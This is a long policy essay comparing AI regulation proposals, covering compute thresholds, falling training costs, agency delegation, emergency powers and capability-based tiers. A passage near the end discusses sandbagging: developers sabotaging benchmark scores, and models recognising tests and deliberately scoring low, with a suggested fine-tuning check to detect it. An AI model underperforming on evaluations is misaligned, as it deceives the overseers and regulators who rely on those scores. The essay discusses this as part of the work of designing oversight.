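The distilled model is the hardest case. In its comments to California's AI working group, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gave distillation as a reason why models below a compute threshold might deserve to be in scope. Counting only the final run leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, but Aguirre's method can exaggerate the problem. A company might use the GPT-4-scale model to label some emails and then train a tiny spam filter on the labels. Aguirre's method would assign the filter 2 × 10^25 FLOP, like the rest of its model family, though it can only recognise spam.

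Overcounting matters little when it only triggers registration, but it matters more at Aguirre's cap. A small model that learned from three models at Grok 4's scale would count as 1.5 × 10^27 and would be illegal, even if it were weaker than all three. A sensible fix would be to use the full causal count for registration and a narrower measure for the ban, perhaps with a capability test.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

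*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as an ordinary regulatory tool, used in nearly every area of policy. It says that a useful threshold has to be a compromise between what people are worried about and what they can measure. Compute is easy to measure, since developers can estimate it before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists some early supporters in the industry. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that a threshold based on capability, or on resources such as compute, could be a starting point for governing superintelligence. Microsoft suggested the same year that compute might be "the best option on offer today".

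*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says the burden on industry is also light, because the few companies capable of frontier training runs make them only once or twice a year. It adds that advanced chips are scarce, so a government could require companies to accept oversight in order to get them. This works better at 10^26 than at 10^24, where there are far more developers to watch.

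Critics reply that compute may be a poor measure of risk even if it is a convenient one. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risk changes at any particular level of compute. The drafts don't identify such a level, and the spread of their thresholds from 10^21 to 10^27 suggests that the drafters couldn't. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler largely accept this criticism. They call compute an imperfect proxy and, like the law article, recommend it as an initial filter.

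A threshold also changes how developers behave. Readers of *On the Gladstone Report* cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to game it. If regulation made training with 10^25 FLOP expensive, researchers would work harder to get the same ability from 9 × 10^24. One reader therefore thought that thresholds should start very low, because governments would never reduce them later, but another asked how a regulator would persuade chip companies, with enormous sales at stake, that any given number was dangerous.

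Reasoning models present the biggest difficulty for compute thresholds because they work through a problem at length before answering, and so use much more compute when they run. Caputo argued in January 2025 that nearly every major regulation, existing or draft, assumed that ability came from larger pre-training runs, at a time when companies were reportedly getting less from them. He noted that researchers disagreed about whether pre-training had reached its limit. He also warned that if companies could reach the frontier by other routes, more of them would, and a regulator could no longer watch only the few it already knew.

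*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the argument with a hypothetical example. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can sample many answers or reason for longer. Ansari finds that existing compute thresholds don't account for this. The ratio surely varies between tasks, but if the example were right, such a model would trigger no duties under California's law and need no training licence under ControlAI's brief. It would just reach medium-concern under the 2024 CAIP bill and would be right at the limit of MIRI's ban. In this case, the low thresholds that Mowshowitz disliked work better than the high ones.

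Supporters of compute thresholds reply that reasoning models get part of their ability from further training, often by reinforcement learning, and that a rule can include this by counting all training. California's rule does so, though one that counts only the final pre-training run would leave it out.

Another reply is that running a model also takes chips, which governments can monitor. Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s limit is the only one in these drafts that deals directly with compute at run time. It would stop someone from making up for a smaller model by running it on 100,000 H100s. It is less clear how the limit would apply to a popular chatbot. Aguirre defines the rate by the compute behind each new output in a series, which suggests that a million separate conversations should count separately. But he also says that the speed of the whole cluster is a good approximation, and by that measure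 a company could exceed the limit just by serving enough customers.

ControlAI's compute licence depends only on a data centre's speed, so it would also apply to compute used to run models, but it doesn't limit how much compute a single model may use.

The MIRI researchers instead argue that governments should act before anyone trains a model that could be dangerous to run. Once such a model exists, they say, controls would also have to cover its use, which would be more invasive. They concede that reasoning models may be an early sign that large training runs are becoming less necessary. They think their proposed agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but could become inadequate if governments waited. This is partly why they also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which few other supporters of compute thresholds have proposed.

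How much the objection matters depends on what a threshold is for. If it only decides whose models a regulator examines first, missing some is tolerable if the regulator has another way to find them. The 2024 CAIP bill's capability definitions and ControlAI's prohibitions both provide one. MIRI's threshold defines what is banned, so a dangerous model below it could be legal. Monitoring run-time compute would help close this gap, but Ansari notes that it raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training does. Training involves a few large jobs by identifiable companies, whereas running a model means handling what millions of people type into it.

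## Who may change the thresholds as training gets cheaper

Every compute threshold in these drafts starts as a fixed number, but developers need less and less compute to reach a given ability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP will take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year later and less than 10^24 after about 2.1 years. At sixfold a year, the drop below 10^24 takes about 1.3 years.

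If the compute needed to match GPT-4's original abilities had fallen threefold a year since its release in March 2023, a developer could have matched them with less than 10^24 FLOP by about the end of 2025. The initial rule in the 2024 CAIP bill would have required GPT-4's developer to register a training plan but required nothing of the later developer. Someone therefore has to be able to change the threshold, and the proposals differ on who that should be.

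### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency improves as the compute needed for a set level of performance falls. Published estimates of this improvement range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Most estimates are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times, using only open models and removing the effect of falling hardware prices.

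The 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability on a common index, it measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach that level fell. Averaging over the levels, with weights the author chose subjectively, gave a halving time of two months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by someone who had produced some of the published figures, warns readers against trusting the specific numbers.

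| Fall in compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years for an ability that cost 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^19 |

A single H100 chip could do the work in the last row in about thirteen hours, so a sixtyfold rate lasting three years seems implausible. If it did last that long, the thresholds would be useless. *The Closing Window* makes the same point about a future in which one consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

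The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to reach an ability that someone else has already reached. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Over the period it covers, improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5, but the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, partly through developers' own techniques. The catching-up figure is probably the one a regulator should care about, because a threshold has to cover the dangerous model that takes the least compute to train, whoever trains it.

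The same study found that the compute developers need for a given ability differs by a factor of up to 61. One company might need 10^25 FLOP to reach an ability that takes another 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and under a compute threshold the more efficient company would count as the smaller concern.

How fast training gets cheaper may also depend on the law. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Part of the evidence is extrapolation. If the finding holds up, a cap on training runs would slow the gains that make the cap obsolete, so governments would have to revise it less often.

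### What the safety groups propose

The 2024 CAIP bill requires the Administrator of its new agency to review the thresholds for high concern by 1 September each year and fix any that are inadequate. According to a summary that Mowshowitz got from Google's Gemini model, the Administrator could also update technical definitions and speed up certain rules. The 10^24 FLOP rule applies only "initially", so the agency could presumably replace that too. If it divided the threshold by three every year, the threshold after the third cut would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

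Congress could reject these changes by passing a joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act. The Act normally delays major new rules for 60 days, but the bill would let the Administrator skip the delay by telling Congress in writing that waiting would prevent the agency from containing a major security risk. Congress could still reject the rule afterwards.

Sixty days matters little for ordinary algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute requirement falls by about a sixth in that time. Efficiency would have to improve sixtyfold a year for the requirement to halve. The clause would be more useful to a regulator who had just learned that some existing class of models was dangerous.

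A second clause, on reissuing rejected rules, is harder to defend. Once Congress has rejected a rule, an agency normally may not issue another that is "substantially the same". The bill would treat a rule as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20 per cent. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the agency could issue one of 8 × 10^22. Mowshowitz defended most of the section but called this clause "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed. He was right, because the thresholds in these proposals differ by factors of up to a million, and a change of 20 per cent is tiny by comparison.

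The group's 2025 bill uses a spending threshold instead, exempting developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, according to the Center for AI Policy. A spending threshold goes out of date faster than a FLOP threshold because chips get cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives yearly improvements of about 1.3 times in computation per dollar and about 3 times in algorithms. Together they cut the cost of training a given ability almost fourfold a year. An ability that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $17 million three years later, far below the exemption limit.

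ControlAI would have an AI Safety Board adjust the thresholds. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives that job to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The US executive branch would first ask companies, on national security grounds, to stop training runs above 10^27 FLOP. The US would then negotiate an agreement with China and any other country that can make advanced chips. The new agency would set compute limits in discussion with the countries that signed, which would make the limits law.

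The agency could lower the cap to make up for better algorithms. It could also raise the cap if that were safe, and Aguirre suggests something like a provable guarantee of safety as the standard. Lowering the cap would be much easier to justify, and it would also shrink his compute-based exemption from strict liability, which is tied to the cap.

A treaty body might be slow to lower the thresholds. Countries that wanted to keep training would have a reason to dispute each reduction, and the wide range of efficiency estimates would make that easier. The MIRI researchers' plan to restrict research into better algorithms would make reductions less necessary, but it would require policing what scientists study.

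### Two bills that keep the decision in Congress

AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and proposals, reproduces a federal bill from December 2024. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either broadly capable or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would have to send Congress any recommended changes to that definition, based on what models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. An Under Secretary of Commerce could forbid a company to release a covered model, but only Congress could change which models are covered.

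Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* adds that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the compute needed to train a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations when the law passed would take about 4.6 × 10^22 seven years later.

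Both the CAIP bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill let Congress make the final decision on a threshold change. If Congress does not act, the agency's new threshold stands under the CAIP bill, but the old one stays in place under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. This difference probably matters more than any other detail of the two procedures, because Congress does not act on most matters.

California has also kept the decision with its legislators. Under S.B. 53, the state's Department of Technology may advise them on redefining the law's terms, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). By contrast, the vetoed S.B. 1047 would have let a state agency set the bill's compute thresholds from 2027, with the original numbers staying in force until the agency acted.

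### The argument for delegation

The case for handing the decision to an agency has five premises:

1. A compute threshold exists to pick out models whose abilities are worth worrying about.
2. The compute needed for those abilities falls, so a fixed threshold misses more such models every year.
3. Nobody can predict the rate well enough to write a schedule into the statute.
4. Someone must therefore revise the threshold repeatedly, using current evidence.
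5. An agency can do this faster than Congress, and with more expertise.

The third premise is the best supported. If a statute lowered its threshold threefold every year but the threshold needed to fall sixtyfold, it would be 400 times too high after two years.

Legislators could avoid a schedule by tying the definition to performance. An early version of S.B. 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a definition doesn't need to be amended as algorithms improve, but developers have to guess how well a model will perform before training it. California's legislators dropped this test after complaints that the bill would hurt innovation, and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

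A federal bill published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its definition has no compute threshold to go out of date, but someone still has to judge which models qualify, and that probably leaves officials with more discretion than a threshold would.

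On the fifth premise, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that agencies can act more easily than Congress and can build up more technical knowledge, but says they are still slow. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer them and publish the final version, which takes between several months and several years. White House review of an important rule typically adds several months. If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, it falls ninefold during a two-year rulemaking.

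Agencies can waive parts of the rulemaking process for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it skipped the usual 30-day wait before a rule on selling AI chips to China took effect. Congress can also shorten the process by statute or set a deadline for the final rule.

The institute's paper also cites American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the threshold caught machines that no longer mattered, and the Clinton administration had to keep raising it to avoid hurting the American computer industry. Eventually the measure stopped making sense, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Officials could still change the number, but that did not help once the measure had failed. Training compute could also fail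 as a measure if developers get more of a model's ability from compute at run time.

An agency also needs staff. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security narrow power to make rules after public comment (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates this position in a definition and says little else about the office. An earlier draft bill authorised $100 million a year and special powers to hire technical experts. An office that cannot afford to hire people who understand training efficiency will have trouble offering more expertise than Congress.

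### What American courts would allow

The nondelegation doctrine is one of three that limit how much of this power Congress can give an agency. It bars Congress from giving away its power to legislate. Courts currently uphold a statute if it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and agencies would fill in details. If the Court adopted a similar test, a law that let an agency define dangerous models however it liked could be struck down.

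The second limit comes from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The institute's paper illustrates the change with electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the statutory phrase "small electric motor" covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor over 1 horsepower was not small, and the department won because its reading was reasonable. Today a court would choose whichever reading it found more faithful to the statute. An agency that decided for itself what "frontier model" meant would risk having a court reject its definition, but one that Congress had explicitly told to define the term would be much safer.

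The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political significance. The paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency update the technical conditions for a frontier model. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of system reaches leading abilities with little compute. It then adds a capability test, and a court might hold that Congress never clearly approved that kind of licensing scheme. A power to change only the compute number would be fairly safe from such a ruling, and much safer than a power to change what the threshold measures.

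The 2024 CAIP bill addresses this problem in Section 6, which declares that Congress intends to delegate authority over the major security risks of advanced AI, authorises the agency to make policy judgements about safety measures, and provides that courts should read the act broadly. This is about as clear as an authorisation can be, which should help under *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine. It would help less if the Court tightened the nondelegation doctrine, because a broader grant means Congress has decided less itself.

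The bill also tells courts how to review the agency's work. A court could set aside a rule that made a definition stricter only on clear and convincing evidence that removing the rule posed no major security risk, or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Neil Chilson, who called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read, objected that the section tried to get around any check from Congress or the courts. Mowshowitz disliked the review clause, and his first instinct was that a judge would laugh at it, but he thought its two exceptions left courts enough room.

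Under another clause, a court that finds part of the act unconstitutional should amend that part rather than strike it out, keeping as much protection against major security risks as the Constitution permits. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, read this as a claim that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought the clause was good law, if Congress could legally give courts that job.

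### Capture and the direction of review

Capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large AI companies could gain from a threshold low enough to burden their smaller rivals or high enough to exclude their own next model. The 2024 CAIP bill bars senior officials from owning AI-related stocks and from lobbying for three years after they leave, and it disqualifies anyone who worked at a leading AI laboratory in the previous three years. Mowshowitz worried about people moving between the government and AI companies but thought these rules might be too harsh.

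*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* concludes that a meaningful part of the gains in efficiency is proprietary. The people who know how little compute a dangerous model would need therefore mostly work at the companies, and the bill would bar them from the agency's senior posts for three years after they left. The agency could ask companies for the information, but companies that wanted a high threshold would have no reason to disclose how efficient they had become.

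Keeping the decision in the legislature does not remove this problem, because companies can lobby legislators too, but it does make changes more public and gives them more democratic legitimacy. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* makes the legitimacy argument against a New York law on frontier models, criticising it for expanding state officials' powers at the expense of legislative oversight.

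Mowshowitz also objected that the yearly review covers only whether the thresholds are adequate. He wanted it to cover whether they are "adequate and necessary", so that the agency would have to drop a threshold that no longer made sense. Falling compute requirements are a reason to lower a threshold only if the abilities it is meant to catch are still dangerous. If years of wide use showed that models with GPT-4's abilities did little harm, lowering the threshold to keep covering such models would be pointless.

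Like the yearly review, the bill's other provisions favor stricter rules, since only rules that increase strictness get special protection from courts. A company that thought a threshold had become too strict would have to persuade an agency with no duty to loosen it. Readers who fear catastrophe may accept this imbalance, because a threshold that is too loose could cause irreversible harm and one that is too strict usually doesn't. But the burden would grow each year as the agency lowered the threshold and ordinary developers ended up above it. The drafters could easily add the two words Mowshowitz suggested to the review clause.

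### Emergency powers

Even a fast rulemaking would be too slow if someone discovered next week that a model already in use was dangerous. For such cases, section 16 of the 2024 CAIP bill lets the President declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security. The declaration would last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During an emergency the government could:

- suspend permits and halt work on frontier AI;
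- order safety precautions;
- seize model weights;
- limit access to hardware;
- impose a general moratorium.

The list ends with any other action consistent with the act that the Administrator "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk". Section 6 states that nothing in it limits these powers, but it places them in section 11, which Mowshowitz says covers appeals. The reference is presumably an error left over from an earlier numbering, though a court reviewing a seizure would have to resolve it.

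The dispute is over who decides that an emergency exists. A President could cite a vague security risk to punish a company or favour its competitors, and a year is long enough to ruin a business. Mowshowitz accepted that governments with emergency powers sometimes invent emergencies. He supported the section anyway, because a President who believed an AI system was about to cause a disaster would act with or without a statute, and he thought it would be worse for the same thing to happen under another name. A commenter on his post wondered, more crudely, whether the government in a real emergency would simply fire missiles at Google's data centres and argue about the law afterwards.

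That reasoning supports some emergency power, but not necessarily one this broad. A statute could require the President to publish evidence within a few days, or let a court review a seizure quickly, and still allow the government to act first. Jules Robins, who wanted the bill to pass in some form, thought better safeguards against overreach probably existed, but he doubted that any framework could deal with the unknowns of advanced AI without powers broad enough to be abused.

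The Center for AI Policy kept emergency powers in its 2025 bill, with specific procedures for intervention and compensation for innocent parties. Compensation would help a company whose model the government had seized by mistake, and having to pay for false alarms would give officials a reason to hesitate.

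## Capability tests that move a model to a higher tier

A compute threshold may miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently, and officials can use an emergency power only after somebody has noticed the danger. Some drafts therefore add capability triggers, which place a model in a tier based on its abilities, regardless of how much compute it took to train.

Capability is much harder to measure than compute. According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, existing tests help people judge how useful a model is for a given task, but nobody has an easy way to tell which model is capable enough, across enough tasks, to endanger humanity.

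### The medium tier of the 2024 CAIP bill

Before training, a medium-concern developer must register a plan that covers purpose, compute and location. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the plan also names whoever is training the system and gives the system's final scores on benchmarks (standard tests) that the agency selects.

Mowshowitz found it weird to ask for scores before training had started, but the request makes sense if the drafters meant a forecast. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies share a similar forecast before a frontier training run, giving its expected compute, dates and capability level. Officials could then compare the forecast with the results. If a company predicted a final score of 60 per cent and the model reached 75 per cent halfway through training, that would suggest the company understood its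 own methods less well than it had thought.

The paper's list also includes a description of the training data, such as how much biological sequence data it contains. Mowshowitz's summary of the bill includes no such item. Adding one would be useful, because a stated purpose like "research assistant" reveals very little about what a model will learn.

Once training starts, the developer must test the system every month, but the largest companies could finish training before their first test is due. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 1,000 H100 chips leaves time for three monthly tests, but 100,000 chips could finish it in little more than a day. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips only 23 days at half speed.

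Tests tied to compute would avoid this problem. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better algorithms. If algorithms stayed the same, a run that passed 10^24 FLOP on its way to 10^26 would need tests at 4 × 10^24, 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, however fast the chips were.

A score of 80 per cent on any listed benchmark halts training and makes the system high-concern, which means it needs permits. A developer who expected to reach that score could apply for the permits first and avoid an interruption, but one who wanted to stay out of the permit system would have a reason to keep scores below 80 per cent.

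### What an 80 per cent score means

Mowshowitz cites the list of benchmarks by its clause number, 3(v)(3)(a)(ii), without naming the tests. The choice of tests matters. For example, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the best-known benchmarks of the time, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics, and a model that guesses at random will get about 25 per cent.

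In December 2023 Google's chief executive claimed a score of 90.0 per cent on MMLU for a version of Gemini, according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024). Soon afterwards Mark Zuckerberg reported around 82 per cent for Meta's latest Llama. Leading models had therefore passed 80 per cent before or soon after the Center for AI Policy published its bill in April 2024.

Small models soon followed. Microsoft reported about 85 per cent for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights released in December 2024. A common estimate of pre-training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Phi-4 learned from roughly ten trillion tokens, which gives about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the bill's threshold for the medium tier, so Microsoft would have had no duty to test it.

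The number of models that enter the permit system would depend heavily on which tests the bill lists. If the list included MMLU, the medium tier would be almost empty. A competent developer could reach the 80 per cent threshold before using 10^24 FLOP, so nearly every language model large enough for monthly tests would reach it in the first month. A list of much harder tests would leave most models in the medium tier and move only unusual ones into the permit system.

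A fixed score threshold also produces false alarms. On a test of 500 questions, a model whose true level was 79 per cent would score 80 or more about 30 per cent of the time, because some sets of questions suit it better than others. Over six monthly tests with fresh questions, it would reach 80 at least once nearly 90 per cent of the time. On a test as long as MMLU, this would rarely happen. A regulator could use long tests, or require two such results in a row before stopping a run.

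### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre's tiers depend on an assessor's judgement instead of a score. His three properties can combine in eight ways. In the table below, GPT-4, AlphaFold and o3 are Aguirre's examples, and the other rows are based on his definitions.

| Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Weak | RT-0 | A spam filter |
| Strong | Weak | Weak | RT-1 | A self-driving car that drives worse than an expert |
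| Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 | GPT-4 |
| Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 | AlphaFold |
| Strong | Strong | Weak | RT-2 | GPT-4 connected to software that lets it act by itself |
| Strong | Weak | Strong | RT-2 | A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert |
| Weak | Strong | Strong | RT-2 | o3, if it counts as weak in autonomy |
| Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 | A general agent with expert skills |

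The two cars show a weakness in setting tiers by counting the properties a system is strong in. A car maker that made its software better at avoiding collisions with people would move from RT-1 to RT-2, and would then have to register its training and pay for independent audits. The count is more convincing at the top tier, where a system strong in all three properties could do almost any task alone as well as an expert.

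Many of the agents sold in 2026 are close to that description. A typical one is a general language model that can write and run code on a software project for hours with little supervision. It is clearly strong in generality, and the company advertises its autonomy. The dispute would be over intelligence, because Aguirre requires a general system to match experts across a broad range of tasks. A developer could argue that its agent matches programmers but not lawyers or accountants and so belongs in RT-2, where it would only have to register the training. In RT-3, the developer would need a government's approval before training began.

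*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article in JOLT Digest, argues that rules that apply only to certain models need clear criteria, and that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. Aguirre's test has three parts, and each depends on the word "strong", so two honest assessors could easily place the same agent a tier apart. An authority could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its decisions on existing systems. Developers could then compare a new model with o3 or AlphaFold instead of arguing about a definition.

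RT-2 and RT-3 both include duties that apply to training, but nobody can observe a model's properties until the model exists. The developer would have to predict them, and a wrong prediction might mean it had trained an RT-3 system without approval.

Appendix B of Aguirre's essay avoids this by requiring registration of training runs based on compute, but his tier table requires registration of models based on their properties, and the two rules give different results for some models. GPT-4 would need registration under Appendix B but not under the table. DeepSeek-R1 used too little compute to need registration under Appendix B, but it would need registration under the table if an assessor judged it both general and expert.

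Aguirre probably uses compute in Appendix B because an official can check it in advance. He told ABC News that the FLOP number "by general consensus is sort of the best thing we have" for judging whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. A government that adopted his plan could reconcile the two rules by registering any run that met either.

### ControlAI's "general intelligence benchmarks"

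The introduction to ControlAI's brief refers to "general intelligence benchmarks", which a regulator could interpret in two ways. If the benchmarks were an alternative to the compute threshold, a small model such as Phi-4 would need a training licence as soon as it scored well enough. If they were an extra condition, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would need a licence only if it also had general abilities, so a large weather model would not need one.

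The first interpretation fits ControlAI's aims better, since the group wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence and an efficient developer might build it with less compute. It would also cover many more companies. Under either interpretation, the regulator would have to choose the tests and the pass mark. A high score on exam questions is weak evidence of general intelligence, because a model could know a lot of law and physics and still fail to plan a week's work.

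### Cases that the tests would miss

Jules Robins worries that narrow training might give an economic forecasting model a broad understanding of the world. This would be hard to detect with benchmarks, because such a model takes in and produces numbers and could not take a multiple-choice test. It would score zero every month however much it had learned. Aguirre's definition of generality suits this case better because it includes tasks the developer never trained the system for, but an assessor would first have to think of those tasks. Mowshowitz, who also considered this loophole, wasn't sure that a narrow purpose would exempt a developer from much under the CAIP bill, and he thought the EU's rules were much worse on this point.

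METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for companies behind the leaders, deals with part of the problem by asking about training data. Under the policy, a company may treat its model as safe from catastrophic risks if three conditions hold:

- The model's general abilities are behind the frontier of a set date, such as early 2024.
- It scores substantially lower than that period's leading models and human experts on cheap tests of dangerous abilities.
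- The company did not specially train it on chemical or biological data.

A company can check the third condition without running a test. This condition would cover a small biology model that the CAIP bill's FLOP rule leaves in the low-concern tier. According to a footnote, biological design tools may also need extra evaluation. The condition would still not cover Robins's forecaster.

A model can score below its real ability on a test, sometimes because the developer arranged it. The CAIP bill would make it a misdemeanour to deliberately sabotage a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny. Mowshowitz wanted it to be a felony because he considered it equivalent to lying on an application, or possibly worse. More ordinarily, careless testing lowers scores without any sabotage. A developer might ask each question once, in a plain prompt, and record 74 per cent, when a user who gave the model a calculator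 and several attempts would get 82. METR found that company policies commonly cover how to draw out a model's full abilities, and a law that relies on scores should do so too.

A model could also hold back by itself, which safety researchers call sandbagging. To do this, it would have to recognize that it was being tested and have aims that a low score would serve. The bill's rule would give such a model a motive, because a score of 80 per cent ends its training. An outside tester could look for sandbagging by fine-tuning a copy of the model on similar questions and checking whether its score rose by more than the extra practice could explain.

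A benchmark also becomes useless as a trigger once every new model passes it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, was one attempt to solve this problem. In a February 2025 article about it, the Center for AI Policy concluded that the only way to make benchmarks harder was to have AI write and score them. A regulator using such benchmarks would be relying on AI systems to decide which AI systems were dangerous.

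The agency might also find it hard to retire an old benchmark, because the 2024 CAIP bill favours stricter rules. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review called the bill's rulemaking section a "one-way ratchet", since the agency would have to make formal findings before making permits easier to get. A test that every new model passes could therefore stay on the list for years and keep pushing harmless models into the high-concern tier.

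Developers can compare models with each other instead of with a fixed score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a relative capability assessment. For example, a developer might check whether a new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that it had already judged safe enough to release. The developer doesn't have to choose the right pass mark, but the earlier judgement must have been correct. The method also fails when both models score 98 per cent, because the scores no longer show which is more capable.

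Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, worried that evaluation methods were not mature enough for the role people expected them to play. It wanted more demanding tests that stay useful as models improve and can rule serious risks in as well as out. A model that scores 30 per cent on a biology exam probably can't help anyone design a virus, so the exam rules out the danger. A model that scores 95 per cent might be able to help, or might only know textbook material. Reaching an 80 per cent threshold on a knowledge test therefore justifies examining a model more closely, but is a weak reason to stop its training.

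Some abilities only become apparent after release, when users connect a model to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. The CAIP bill's duty to stop training does not address a model that has already been trained and released. The original S.B. 1047 tried to address this problem before training. According to the California Legislature, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and account for modifications after training. This would be hard to do, since some of those modifications would rely on techniques not yet invented.

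AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, recommends sorting systems into tiers repeatedly, from before pre-training until after deployment. It also recommends considering how a system's abilities could become threats in use, which depends partly on what its users can do. This seems more realistic than a single decision before training. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards when the model moves up a tier, or withdraw it. The CAIP bill could adopt the idea by extending its monthly tests past release and replacing the duty to stop training with a duty to restrict access.

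### Start-ups with efficient models

A capability trigger applies to developers of any size. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, objected to this in the early version of S.B. 1047, which covered some models because of their expected performance. He argued that as training became more efficient, start-ups would be able to build such models and would have the same duties as Google.

The cost of training is falling almost fourfold a year, which supports his argument. At that rate, an ability that cost $100 million to train in 2024 would cost about $1.7 million in 2027, which a company with ten engineers might be able to afford. Before training, the company would have to build the means to shut the model down fully and comply with the bill's other requirements, even though the model would be no more capable than ones the public had been using for three years.

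Supporters of capability triggers reply that risk follows capability, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whatever the size of its developer. Heim and Koessler give this some support in *Training Compute Thresholds*, where they call compute "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm than for capabilities. They would let regulators require precautions based on compute alone, as long as these could be lifted later if they proved unnecessary. But they think compute thresholds alone should generally not decide which safeguards a developer ultimately has to adopt.

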